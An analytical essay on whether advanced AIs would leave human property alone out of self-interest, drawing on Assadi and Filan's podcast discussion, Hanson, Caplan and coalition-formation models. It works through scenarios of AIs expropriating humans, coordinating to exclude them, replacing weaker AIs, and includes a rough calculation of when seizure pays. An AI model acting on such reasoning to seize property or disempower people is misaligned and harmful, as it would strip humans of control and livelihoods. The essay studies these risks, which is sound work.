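# Would AIs respect human property to protect their own? Arguments from precedent and reputation

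## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Advanced AI systems may one day do nearly all the work in an economy whose land, companies and machines still belong to humans. Some writers think that such systems would respect human property even if they didn't care about its owners and had nothing to fear from them, because taking it would damage rules or relationships that the AIs' own wealth depends on. Critics answer that AIs could keep those rules among themselves and stop applying them to humans. People planning economic policy for an automated future often assume that AIs will respect human property. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to share out income once wages shrink, concedes that a sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero, but the rest of its analysis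 assumes that this does not happen.

### The situation and the basic terms

The clearest recent picture of the scenario comes from Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* and in his conversation with Daniel Filan (2026) on episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. In it, for some decades, AIs do certain things better than people and others worse, so the two have to work together and the AIs become part of the existing system of contracts and titles. Humans eventually become obsolete, meaning that they can no longer earn anything by working, and live on rent, dividends and interest. They still own land, shares, data centres and whatever else people own now, except the AIs, which work for wages and hold property of their own. Humans are also the weaker party and could not defend what they own by force.

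The argument assumes that the AIs have something to lose. An AI with no possessions and no customers would risk nothing by robbing a human, which is one reason Assadi wants the law to let AIs own property.

A property right lets its holder use a thing, stop others from using it, and keep what it earns. Assadi says in the interview that if nobody owned houses, he would have to go door to door every day looking for an empty one. He also says that a restaurant owner who keeps the profit tries harder than a manager on a fixed salary, and that an owner who expects to lose the restaurant tomorrow may not bother to clean the floors.

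Expropriation means taking property from its owner without consent or fair payment. It can be done by force, as when armed men throw an owner out of her restaurant, or by law, as when a legislature transfers the building to somebody else for nothing. It is not expropriation if a council makes her sell at the market price to widen a road. AIs that had come to control courts and parliaments might be able to expropriate people through the law, without ever needing force.

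### Two selfish reasons to hold back

According to the precedent argument, an AI strong enough to take human property today will probably face stronger AIs later. If it helps establish that the strong may take property from owners who can no longer defend themselves, its own property is more likely to be seized later, so it does better to respect human property.

The reputation argument concerns present trade. An AI that robs humans shows observers how it treats those who cannot retaliate, and they may then refuse to deal with it or offer it worse terms. If the trade it would lose is worth more than what it would steal, the AI is better off not robbing humans.

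The two arguments depend on different beliefs about the AI's future. Fear of precedent can restrain an AI only if it expects to be weak one day, though it can do so even if every trading partner would overlook the theft. Concern for reputation can restrain even an AI that is certain it will stay on top, provided that it needs trading partners. Writers often combine the two. Assadi suggested to Filan that even AIs whom nobody could expropriate might spare humans, because weaker AIs would otherwise worry about their own holdings and stop working for the same wages. The stronger AIs would then lose trade because the weaker ones feared the precedent.

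The precedent argument relies on the idea of a focal point. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, with no phones, will probably both go to the big clock. It may be no better a meeting place than the ticket office, but each friend expects the other to choose it. Similarly, Assadi thinks that people respect one another's property largely because they expect others to do the same, and that a conspicuous exception makes everyone less sure where the rule stops.

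The reputation argument depends on repeated dealing. In *44*, an earlier episode of the podcast, Filan (2025) mentioned that somebody stole his phone in Britain and that going back to pursue the matter would cost more than the phone was worth. Courts are too expensive for most small disputes. But an airline that takes his money will normally fly him, because he can complain publicly if it doesn't and the airline has many more tickets to sell.

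Both arguments weaken when a system or coalition is dominant, meaning that no other party, alone or combined with others, could resist or punish it. The strongest party is not dominant if the others could stop it by acting together. For example, the biggest child in a playground can take any other child's lunch, but has to be careful if the rest might gang up. If all the others together could not stop that child, the child would be dominant and would not need to care much what they thought of the theft.

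### Other reasons, which are not these

An AI might leave human property alone for reasons that have nothing to do with precedent or reputation. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) distinguishes three ways AI conduct might come to fit human values: people force the AI to comply, the AI arrives at the same morality by itself, or it accepts a bargain because the bargain serves its ends. The arguments from precedent and reputation are closest to the third, since they also appeal to the AI's advantage. But they don't require the AI to make a deal with humans, and the parties it worries about may all be other AIs.

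If AIs cared about humans, this discussion would be unnecessary, because an AI that wanted people to flourish would not want to ruin them. An AI without such care might still respect property titles because its developers trained it to obey the law, whether or not it benefited from doing so. Assadi expects the first capable AIs to be fairly easy to train in this way. But he told Filan he worries that the values of later generations will drift from those of the early ones as people and markets select and copy AIs. He wants the property system to protect people once training no longer does. A present-day model's refusal to steal is therefore weak evidence for either argument. The refusal may simply result from training, and we could infer little from it about a successor that obeyed the law only when it benefited from doing so.

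Fear of human resistance is also a selfish motive, and so is easier to confuse with the two arguments. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives it a simple form. An AI that puts no weight on human welfare wants zinc, which humans own, in order to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc and earn E. If it steals the zinc and humans do nothing, it earns S. If it steals and they punish it, with fines, say, or a cap on its electricity, it ends up with −P. Thompson assumes that

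S > E > −P,

so theft is the best outcome for the AI when it goes unpunished and the worst when it does not. Humans move second. They will punish if doing so costs them less than putting up with the loss, and an AI that foresees this will buy its zinc.

In that model, the penalty P is a deterrent only if humans can impose it. The precedent and reputation arguments apply to the case in which they can't. There are intermediate cases, because a losing side can still do damage. Assadi pointed to insurgencies and observed that computers are easier to wreck than land, but he declined to build on the point. It belongs to a separate dispute about how much harm humans could do while losing.

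### From Hanson's retirees to the present debate

The comparison of humans to pensioners in a machine economy goes back at least to 2009, when the economist Robin Hanson published "Prefer Law to Values", a blog post that Assadi cites. Hanson had asked his students what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below people in status. At a workshop the same season, he heard about two dozen specialists mostly agree that the important thing was to give future robots the right values. He thought both groups had missed something.

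Suppose, he wrote, that you had to leave your country and choose another. You would want to know and like some of the people, find buyers for your skills and cheap goods in the shops, and live without much fear of robbery or violence. If you were retiring, the market for your skills would matter less, but the rest would matter just as much. You would be unlikely to choose a country because its inhabitants were short and sickly, or because of their answers to a survey of values.

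Hanson applied the working migrant's list to the period in which robots are not vastly more capable than people, when humans should want able and peaceful partners. He applied the retiree's list to the later period, when humans have little to sell and mostly need the robots to respect their property. In a rich enough universe, their savings should then buy them a comfortable place, if not a central one. His condition was that the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans.

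The argument depends heavily on that condition. A foreign pensioner's savings are safe largely because the same courts protect the savings of natives, who would suffer if they let those courts decay. If the country ran separate courts for foreigners, natives could neglect them without harming themselves. Hanson treated a shared law as something that people should work to create and preserve, and his post does not explain why robots would choose one law over two.

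He came closer to an explanation in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of "ems", software emulations of individual human brains. In his outline of the scenario on the website of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, all humans soon have to retire, but as a group they are rich and getting richer. Ems typically run at a thousand times human speed, and those that last work for perhaps a century of subjective time before they too must retire, to a slower speed.

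Hanson considered whether working ems would rob human retirees in a passage that his fellow economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016). He observed that people today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would threaten the legal, financial and political order on which everybody relies, and partly because of social ties. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since workers expect to grow old but ems do not expect to become human. But retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways, so ems might be reluctant to expropriate humans if both relied on the same or closely connected institutions and if many personal ties survived. Apart from the personal ties, this is the precedent argument in outline.

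Caplan objected that ems would live through millennia in a single human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over that year would be around 40 percent. (This implies roughly a hundred generations, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.) Hanson replied, in an exchange that Econlib (2016) carried the following week, that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era. Caplan was unsatisfied, with some reason, since he had calculated the risk for the first year alone. His calculation does assume that every generation runs the same independent risk, and a rule that a hundred generations have kept may well be harder to break than a new one. Still, if ems respect human property only because it benefits them, they could stop whenever they reconsider whether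 it does, and fast minds could reconsider many times in a human lifetime.

The debate took its present shape from 2024 onwards. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argued that rights to contract, own property and sue would let humans and AIs make many small trades, worth more to both than a fight. Matthew Barnett was recommending the paper by August 2024, in a post of the same name. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be lethal by default, replied to such arguments in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that AIs could coordinate without including humans. Thompson argued that an AI that no one could punish might still limit what it took from humans if they could flee to a rival AI, if it expected to live off their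 output for a long time, or if it wanted goods they had not yet made. Assadi extended the case to humans who produce nothing, and Sekatskaya has since proposed replacing control by threat with a social contract between humans and AIs.

Thompson's mechanisms and Salib and Goldstein's trades work only if humans still have something to offer. For people who merely own things, the case for AIs respecting their property has to rest on precedent and on the AIs' reputation with third parties.

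### Where the two sides part

Both arguments work only if observers place the humans whose property is seized in a class that includes themselves, and so see the seizure as a warning. An AI that watches humans lose their land might conclude that owners are unsafe once they stop being useful, and that it will stop being useful too. Or it might conclude only that humans are unsafe, much as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen do not start locking their doors.

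AIs may not need to judge one another by how they treat humans. A bank checks a borrower's credit history because it can't read his mind. If Anyone Builds It suggests that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds directly, in which case they would learn little more from seeing how other AIs treat humans. Assadi doubts this, arguing that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If inspection were possible, it would weaken the reputation argument more than the precedent argument, because an AI cannot inspect a successor that nobody has built yet.

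Finally, there may not be several independent AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares treat any number of instances that work towards the same end as parts of one AI, so a million copies with a single goal would include no outside observers or separate owners to alarm. They say it is hard to predict whether one such system will come to dominate. Assadi thinks a sudden leap by a single system is unlikely, but he accepts that a system able to defeat humanity alone and rebuild the economy in days would have no instrumental reason not to steal everything.

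## Why would an AI that expects stronger successors leave human property alone?

Assadi's argument is about a world with many AIs, none of which could run everything by itself. Suppose one of them has worked for some years and invested its wages in shares and a data centre. Better models then come out until nobody will pay for its work. It is now in the position humans were in a few years earlier, with savings it could not defend against more capable AIs.

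The safety of the old AI's savings may depend on how AIs treated humans earlier. If they took everything from people who were no longer useful, they set a precedent for stronger AIs to do the same to the old AI, now that it is no longer useful either. Assadi thinks that an AI will foresee this while it is still strong, and so will leave human property alone.

The successors gain nothing by rewarding the old AI for its restraint. They would have to leave its property alone for the same reason it left the humans' property alone, which is that they also expect to be overtaken. If every generation so far has left its predecessors' property alone, each new one can expect the next to do the same.

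Assadi compares this reasoning to that of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller turned against the regime when persecution spread further than he had assumed it would, to Christians with recent Jewish ancestors, including some in his own congregation.

Assadi thinks an AI doesn't need a natural feeling for property to respect it, since humans don't have much of one either. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers, who expect a hunter to share his kill with the group, and ridicule, shun and occasionally murder a skilled hunter who refuses. Assadi thinks people in large societies respect property because it helps them live and work together, and that AIs would want it for the same reason. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips.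 It might prefer to own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but a revolution could fail, so it would have to weigh that plan against working and investing.

The AI does have to want something in the future that money can buy. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan asked which AIs should own property, and Assadi said those whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. He thought this ruled out Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model.

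Robbing humans could also hurt an AI that is itself safe from robbery. If other owners fear losing what they have, they will work and invest less, leaving the safe AI with less to buy. This matters only if the frightened owners are productive. Humans who do no work can't respond by working less, but they could run down their investments, and Assadi worries about damage to capital markets. Once AIs had taken those investments, though, how the humans felt about them would make no difference. Any lasting harm would have to come from other AIs that saw the seizure and became less confident that their own property was secure.

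### Taking Alaska

Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska. He values the property there, excluding what the federal government owns, at roughly $1 trillion. The 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would win a war if it came to that. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because taking Alaska would make every other owner wonder who was next. Divided among all other Americans, the property would come to about $3,000 each. A homeowner in Idaho could easily lose more than that if buyers began to doubt whether anyone's title was good.

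Filan didn't think AIs would see humans the way other Americans see Alaskans. Alaskans own a lot of guns and would put up some fight. He also saw himself as in much the same position as an Alaskan, and he doubted that an AI doing all the work would see itself as in much the same position as a human doing none.

Assadi said in reply to a later question that Alaska was a hypothetical, not evidence, which seems right. Too many things protect Alaskans at once. They have relatives in other states and senators in Washington, and they produce oil and fish that other people want. A closer comparison would be a state whose people made nothing, could not vote and had no family elsewhere. It is less obvious that the other 49 states would leave them alone.

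### War Communism

Assadi's example of a government that took almost everything is Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy later called War Communism, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned food from the peasants, suppressed private trade and promised to prepare to abolish money. Leon Trotsky recalled Lenin predicting that within half a year they would have the greatest state in the world. Instead, Assadi told Filan, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

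Two economic historians have reconstructed what happened. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimated Russia's national income for each year from 1913 to 1928. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, then set out the worst years by sector, as percentages of the 1913 level within the later Soviet borders:

| Year | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Agriculture | National income per head |
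|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 73 | 78 | 80 | 77 |
| 1918 | 31 | 74 | 61 | 47 |
| 1919 | 17 | 49 | 53 | 41 |
| 1920 | 17 | 44 | 50 | 41 |
| 1921 | 16 | 49 | 45 | 37 |
| 1922 | 22 | 54 | 54 | 43 |

Assadi's 80 per cent is about right for large factories. It is a little high for industry as a whole, which fell by only about three quarters because small workshops held up better. His figure for the grain harvest is plausible, given that farm output as a whole halved. Wages are harder to compare because, by the end of the civil war, money wages were worth only 4 per cent of their pre-war value but factories were paying workers in goods.

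The collapse was about as bad as Assadi says, but it is harder to tell how much of it to blame on confiscation. Income per head had already fallen by almost a quarter by 1917. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes an economy close to collapse when the Bolsheviks took power, with transport breaking down and raw materials running short. In March 1918 they signed a peace treaty that gave up territory with two fifths of the country's industrial resources. The figures in the table also cover all the land that later became Soviet, including Ukraine and Siberia, which the Bolsheviks did not control for much of this time. In 1921 there was a drought, after several bad harvests.

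Still, the timing points to confiscation. Output fell fastest in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and the fall was concentrated in sectors that the government nationalised early. Half of large industry's total loss came in that year. Harrison and Markevich also cite the economist L. N. Litoshenko, who found that between 1917 and 1919 peasants cut their sowing by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12 per cent in those without. These figures suggest that more than half of the fall was not due to nearby fighting, although peasants far from the front also lost sons and horses to the armies and had little to buy with their earnings.

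The economy did not revive when the fighting stopped, either. It began to recover in 1922, after the government let peasants sell their surplus again, and total output passed its 1913 level about five years later. Harrison and Markevich think confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, but they say the subject still needs a definitive study.

Small workshops' output dropped by a third in 1919, although public ownership seems to have reached the smallest of them only towards the end of 1920. Their owners may have seen what had happened to the big factories and stopped making an effort, as Assadi's second channel predicts, or they may have been unable to get coal.

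Even if confiscation caused most of the collapse, the Bolsheviks were robbing people who worked. A peasant who expects to lose his surplus grain will grow less of it, but a retired human who lost her shares to an AI would not produce less, because she was already producing nothing. War Communism is therefore good evidence that producers need secure property, but much weaker evidence that they would stop working if only people who produced nothing lost theirs.

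The peasants' story is closer to the precedent argument. Soon after the revolution, village communities seized most of the landlords' estates, and often the fields of neighbours who had set up farms of their own. By the early summer of 1918, the government was requisitioning the villagers' grain. The danger that their own property would be taken next had not stopped them from seizing the land. Holding back might not have helped them, because the Bolsheviks needed to feed the towns and the army and would probably have taken the grain anyway.

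### Cutting off those who produce nothing

Filan's main objection was that AIs could rob humans under a rule that protects working AIs. Assadi had imagined three grades of AI above the humans, from A, the weakest, to C, the best, all with work to do. He said that if the stronger AIs rob the humans, the A AIs will worry that they are next. Filan questioned this because the A AIs do some useful work and humans do none, so the stronger AIs could rob only those who produce nothing.

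Assadi replied that the A AIs would not be useful forever. One day they would have no work but would still own what they had accumulated, so they would not want to have helped establish the rule "He who does not work, neither shall he eat".

The argument depends mostly on this reply, which assumes that AIs keep improving long after they have overtaken humans. Filan found that plausible, but he thought there might eventually be a best possible AI, which used every atom as well as it could and had no successor to fear. That AI could safely rob its predecessor, and a predecessor that knew this would have less reason to refrain from stealing.

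Assadi answered that economies change even when physics and engineering do not. When he was twelve, children wanted Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber bands worn on the wrist. At another time they might want slap bracelets, and the AI that was best at making one might not be the best at making the other. He called the idea very speculative. But an AI that had reached the limits of engineering could presumably learn to make whichever product was in demand.

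Assadi also suggested that AIs might choose to retire, and so would want a rule that protects those who no longer work. Filan pointed out that people who build AIs to work would rather build ones that don't want to stop. Assadi thought the hope of retiring might make an AI work harder, as it does for start-up founders who plan to get rich in ten years and then sail around the world. But he had no idea whether AIs would want to retire, and his argument didn't depend on it.

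An AI could also escape obsolescence by upgrading. If each A can turn itself into a B and later into a C, it never becomes obsolete like the humans, so it can let others rob them without much worry. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, because developers can keep records of an AI's training data, look at all its neurons and design it from the start for later improvement, whereas brains did not evolve to be upgraded. Assadi answered that a digital copy of a human brain would have many of the same advantages. He added that upgrading humans did not have to be as cheap as upgrading AIs, since so much human property would be at stake.

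Upgrades would certainly help humans, but mostly because people who could keep up with AIs would still have something to sell and so wouldn't need the precedent argument. If neither humans nor AIs can keep upgrading, both have reason to want protection for the obsolete. Humans fare worst if only AIs can keep upgrading, and Filan leans toward expecting that.

Filan also applied the argument to people. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects AIs to become much stronger than humans should stop eating pigs, to set a good example. Yet most of the people he knows who work on AI risk eat meat, although more of them are vegetarian than in the general population. Assadi replied that pigs don't refrain from violence themselves, and that most people have never thought about the example they are setting for AIs, whereas AIs will know that more AIs are coming. But the second point doesn't fit the people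 Filan had in mind, whose job is to think about future AIs. They may doubt that an AI would follow their example, but a strong AI could have the same doubt about its successors.

### A strike by the weaker AIs

Some AIs might know that they will never become obsolete. In Filan's example, the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. The best AIs have no reason to fear successors, so it is unclear what would stop them from robbing the humans.

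Assadi again answered that if the best AIs took humans' property, weaker AIs would expect to lose theirs next. The weaker AIs might go on a general strike, and even if the best AIs could survive it, they could lose more from higher labour costs than the humans' property was worth.

Higher wages are more plausible than a strike. A strike would require the weaker AIs to act together, and each would be tempted to go back to work while the others stayed out. But a worker that thinks it may lose its savings can ask for more money on its own, or decide that saving is pointless and work less.

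Filan suggested that the best AIs might then get rid of the weaker ones too, and run more copies of themselves on the computers they had taken. Assadi agreed that human conquerors cannot do this. If the other states took Alaska, for example, they could not fill it with copies of their own people. But he replied that the weaker AIs might see this coming and destroy their own data centre, leaving nothing to steal. Filan expected that owners would protect computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi said that the opposite had happened. Early computers were kept in locked rooms, whereas he has dropped his laptop many times. They agreed that the question was open.

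Assadi also argued that some jobs will always suit small AIs, because nobody wants to build a huge AI for simple, repetitive work. The best AIs could kill all the existing small ones and take their possessions, but they would then have to build replacements.

The threat of a strike might protect the small AIs' jobs, but it does less to protect their savings. If small AIs are cheap to make, the best AIs could rob the old ones and replace them with new ones that own nothing, so the threat would do little to deter them.

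### One seizure leading to others

The precedent argument depends on one seizure making the next more likely. Filan pointed out that this is also a danger. Suppose taking human property is not quite in any AI's interest, but each AI still has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying, the figure Caplan used for ems. Among 200 AIs acting independently, at least one would probably try. If one succeeded, the rule would be weaker and the others would have less reason to keep it, so seizures could spread from AI to AI.

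Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police one another, since a thief would endanger a system they all relied on. Filan replied that policing would be hard if the thief ran the government. It would also take effort, and each AI would probably prefer that another one did it.

Russia's history gives the worry some support. The New Economic Policy of 1921 gave peasants back the right to trade, and farming recovered. But Stalin had learned in the civil war how to feed an army by taking grain, and Harrison and Markevich describe how he deliberately went back to confiscating it a few years later.

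### Why AIs should own something first

Assadi wants to give AIs something to lose by granting them the legal right to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own shares, bonds and land, as people do. He wants these rights established while AIs still need humans, so that by the time human labour is obsolete, AIs' wealth will depend on the same institutions as everyone else's.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case for giving AIs a stake in existing law, using taxes as his example. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to support old people. She pays because it is easier than emigrating or breaking the law, not because she is devoted to the recipients. If the rate were 99 per cent, or if the law forbade her to work, she might choose to leave or break the law. Patel wants AIs to be in the position of the taxpayer who finds it easier to comply.

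A commenter on the post objected that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. The commenter argued that governments have needed workers and may stop looking after people they no longer need. This objection is also a problem for Assadi. American pensioners vote, so the taxpayer would find it hard to stop paying them even if she wanted to. Shareholders who have neither votes nor work depend entirely on other people having reasons to enforce their titles.

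Assadi's other reason for giving AIs rights is that if the law gives rights to every human and to no AI, "AIs against humans" becomes the obvious division in a future war. Otherwise, he sees no particular reason why the sides should form that way. The world can be divided in many ways, and a war could as easily be between two alliances that each contained both AIs and humans.

He supports this with examples of slave revolts. In the Third Servile War, Spartacus's revolt against Rome, rebels crucified captured Roman citizens. In 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the first ruler of independent Haiti, ordered the killing of the remaining French there. Both revolts pitted slaves against free people in general, including those who had never owned slaves.

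These cases suggest that denying a group its rights can make a division deadly, but they are weaker evidence that granting rights ends the division. Free AIs would still think, reproduce and earn their living differently from humans, and they might consider those differences when deciding whose property to take.

### Who would build an AI that keeps its wages?

Companies pay the high cost of training an advanced AI because they expect to sell its work. If the AI keeps the money, they have little reason to build it. In his earlier interview with Salib, Filan wondered whether proposals like this were secretly proposals to pause AI, and he later asked Assadi the same question.

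Assadi first answered that companies could build AIs that wanted to pay them back. He thought it would be fairly easy for Anthropic to train a model that willingly handed over most or all of its wages. Filan suspected that this would get harder as AIs became able to do much longer tasks, perhaps those that take a person about six months. If it did, Assadi said, companies would stop building AIs they could not align, so the proposal would act as a pause that begins only if alignment turns out to be difficult. He counted this as an advantage.

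Filan then asked why anyone would still need property rights, since a company that can train an AI to give away its wages can presumably train it not to rob people. Assadi agreed that his proposal would be pointless if alignment were sure to work forever, but he expects the values of later AIs to drift.

An AI that gives all its wages to its maker owns nothing, so fear of setting a precedent cannot restrain it, and humans are relying on its training alone. An AI whose values have drifted enough that it keeps its wages will still have very little to lose at first. Fear of precedent protects humans only once such AIs have built up some wealth, and their values might change faster than their wealth grows.

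Assadi mentioned a compromise that would help with this. The law could give the company a share of the AI's earnings, somewhat like equity, and leave the AI with the rest. Filan found this more convincing than voluntary payment, and gave a 10 per cent tax as an example. The AI would then have property from the start, and its maker would have some income, though 10 per cent might not cover the cost of training.

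Filan also considered whether people might build AIs just to trade with them. An AI that invented cancer treatments would benefit everyone who bought them, even if it kept all the profit. But the benefit would be spread across the world, while one company paid for the training. Assadi compared the training cost to the signing bonuses his employer has paid to attract staff, but conceded that the comparison didn't work. As he understood it, training a model costs roughly as much as running it over its lifetime, and nobody gets a signing bonus worth half of their total pay.

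Finally, Filan asked whether companies would try even harder to align AIs that had no rights, since those AIs might revolt. Assadi answered by citing the debate in the Virginia legislature after Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831, in which somebody compared keeping slaves to running a tiger farm, where the farmer gets the profit but the neighbours share the danger. Similarly, a company would suffer only part of the damage if its unpaid AIs joined a revolt. It would take more care to align an AI that earned wages, because it would bear the whole loss if the AI refused to hand them over.

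### What the argument needs

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at around 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He and Filan ended by listing the assumptions behind his case. With the ones that came out along the way, the precedent argument needs roughly the following:

- AIs own property, or expect to, and care what it will buy them in future.
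- Many AIs exist, at different levels of ability, and no AI or close alliance of AIs can do without the rest.
- Better AIs keep arriving, so that each AI expects to stop being useful one day and cannot upgrade its way out. If the best AIs are an exception, the weaker ones must be costly to replace.
- AIs regard humans as owners like themselves. They must not find it easy to switch to a rule that protects only AIs, or only those who are very good at coordinating.
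- Later AIs know how earlier ones treated humans, and are more likely to rob their own predecessors if the earlier ones robbed people.
- What an AI would gain by taking human property is worth less to it than the added danger to its own property and the work that others would stop doing.
- AIs don't hate humans or want to dispossess them for its own sake, and humans are not attacking AIs. Assadi said he was "not at all optimistic" about humans who waged a campaign of terrorism against AIs.
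- When an AI does rob somebody, others stop it before the habit spreads.

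## When does fear of being next restrain the strong?

An AI considering taking human property has to weigh the gain against the added danger to what it already owns. Assadi made this comparison for Alaska but gave no general rule. The rough calculation below is one attempt at a rule, and it does not come from Assadi or any other writer discussed here.

### How much danger would be enough?

Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what each of them already has. Every AI's holdings then grow by the fraction

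h / (1 − h).

If humans owned 10 per cent of all property, for example, taking it would make each AI about 11 per cent richer, because the AIs would be dividing 10 units among owners who already had 90.

Suppose also that the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. It uses its gains at once, say by turning the humans' land into paperclips, and later either keeps its original holdings or loses them all. Seizing human property then benefits the AI on average unless it raises the AI's chance of losing everything by more than h/(1 − h), where h is the humans' share of all wealth. That threshold is about 2 percentage points if humans own 2 per cent, 11 points if they own 10 per cent and 100 points if they own half. In the last case, seizure doubles the AI's wealth, so the AI breaks even when it is certain to lose its original holdings later.

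Most wealth takes longer to use up. If the AI still holds the humans' land when a stronger AI takes its property, it loses that land too, so it has less reason to steal it. The AI then gains from seizure unless seizure cuts its chance of keeping its property by at least the fraction h. For an AI otherwise certain to keep its property, the break-even reductions become 2, 10 and 50 percentage points. This correction barely changes the figure when humans own little, but halves it when they own half.

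A risk-averse AI is easier to deter, because a loss would hurt it more than an equal gain would help. Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner, however rich they are. An AI with these preferences would never accept any added risk of losing everything. If a later seizure would instead leave it with 1 per cent of its property, its break-even point is −ln(1 − h)/ln(100).

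A seizure could also reduce trade by frightening others into working and investing less. If this cost each AI 2 per cent of its wealth, an AI that added 2 per cent to its wealth by taking from humans would end up no better off, even if nobody ever robbed it in return. The table combines these effects for an AI whose property would otherwise be safe and which, if robbed, would lose its gains along with the rest.

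| Humans' share of all wealth | Gain to each AI | Added risk that deters a risk-neutral AI | Added risk that deters a risk-averse AI | The same, if it also loses 2% through trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2 points | 0.4 points | none needed |
| 10% | 11% | 10 points | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 100% | 50 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| 90% | 900% | 90 points | 50 points | 50 points |

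So fear of precedent protects small holdings much better than large ones. This is awkward for Assadi's proposal, because humans would start out owning nearly everything. AIs that had just begun to earn would have the most to gain from a seizure and the least to lose. The fear would protect humans best later, when they had become minor owners in a much bigger economy. They need not be poor by then, since 2 per cent of an economy that had grown a hundredfold would be worth twice everything that people own today.

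The calculation also assumes that the AIs act together. Suppose instead that a hundred equally rich AIs own 90 per cent of all wealth, and one of them can take the humans' 10 per cent for itself. The theft would make it about twelve times as rich but endanger all hundred. It would go ahead unless the theft raised its own risk of ruin by about 92 percentage points. A bad precedent is unlikely to do that, so the other AIs would have to stop the theft.

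They would want to, but each would rather leave the work to the others, which is Filan's worry about policing. The economists Boyce and Bruner (2009) found this problem in a model of anarchy where players can give up part of what they own to protect everyone's property. In the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own conduct, no one contributes anything. A king who taxed the players and provided the protection could end the conflict completely, but he would be tempted to keep the surplus.

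### Warlords who cannot trust each other

The table shows how much added danger would deter an AI, but not whether a seizure would add that much. One way to check this is to work out who could rob whom after the seizure. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, does this for dictatorships and juntas.

In the model, each party's power is fixed and known to everyone. In the simplest version, a group can expel the others if it has more than half the power of everyone still present. Expelled parties lose their power and never come back. The survivors divide all the wealth in proportion to their power, so each party wants to belong to the weakest possible surviving group. Nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally later, which is called a commitment problem.

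A group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the rest. Because this definition refers to itself, we apply it to the smallest groups first. A single party is self-enforcing because it has nobody to expel. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal in power, since otherwise the stronger one has more than half the power and can expel the other. Once we know which pairs are self-enforcing, we can check groups of three, then four, and so on.

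Acemoglu and his co-authors proved that, barring exact ties, the weakest self-enforcing group with more than half of all the power ends up in charge. If no group smaller than the whole qualifies, everybody stays. They derived this result both from a short list of axioms and from a game in which the parties propose expulsions and vote on them.

Suppose there are three warlords: Ada has 2,000 soldiers, Ben has 3,000 and Cleo has 4,000. Ben and Cleo could easily expel Ada, but Ben refuses because he would then be alone with Cleo, who would expel him next. Ada won't join either of them against the other for the same reason. Nobody can win alone, and all three survive.

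If Ada instead has only 500 soldiers, Cleo's 4,000 are more than half of the total of 7,500, so Cleo expels the other two and rules alone. Ben loses everything too, though he is as strong as before.

If Dov joins with 5,000 soldiers and Ada has 500, Ben, Cleo and Dov can safely expel Ada together. Any two of them could then expel the third, but the weaker of those two would become the next victim, so the three stay together.

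Ada's safety in the three-warlord case depends on the difference in size between her neighbours' armies. Cleo has 1,000 more soldiers than Ben, so Ada needs more than 1,000 to stop Cleo from having a majority. If the difference were ten soldiers, Ada would be safe with eleven. But if Ben and Cleo were exactly equal, neither could expel the other, so they could expel Ada without fear of being next.

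Strength doesn't guarantee safety either. If Ada had 10,000 soldiers in the four-warlord case, the other three would expel her. They have 12,000 between them, and any who sided with her would end up in a group she could dominate.

With larger numbers of roughly equal parties, stable groups have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on, where each size is one more than twice the previous one. Seven AIs of about the same strength could therefore expel a nearly powerless group of humans and remain stable, because three of the seven would be too weak to expel the other four, and any group of four, five or six would itself fall apart.

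Making expulsion harder can make the weak less safe. Suppose that a group needs 58 per cent of the power to expel anyone, instead of a bare majority, and that the warlords Ada, Ben and Cleo still have 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 soldiers. If Ada were gone, Cleo would have only 57 per cent of the remaining soldiers, too few to expel Ben. Ben therefore no longer has a reason to protect Ada, and he and Cleo, who have 78 per cent of the total, expel her. A treaty between Ben and Cleo would have the same effect, if they could make it binding.

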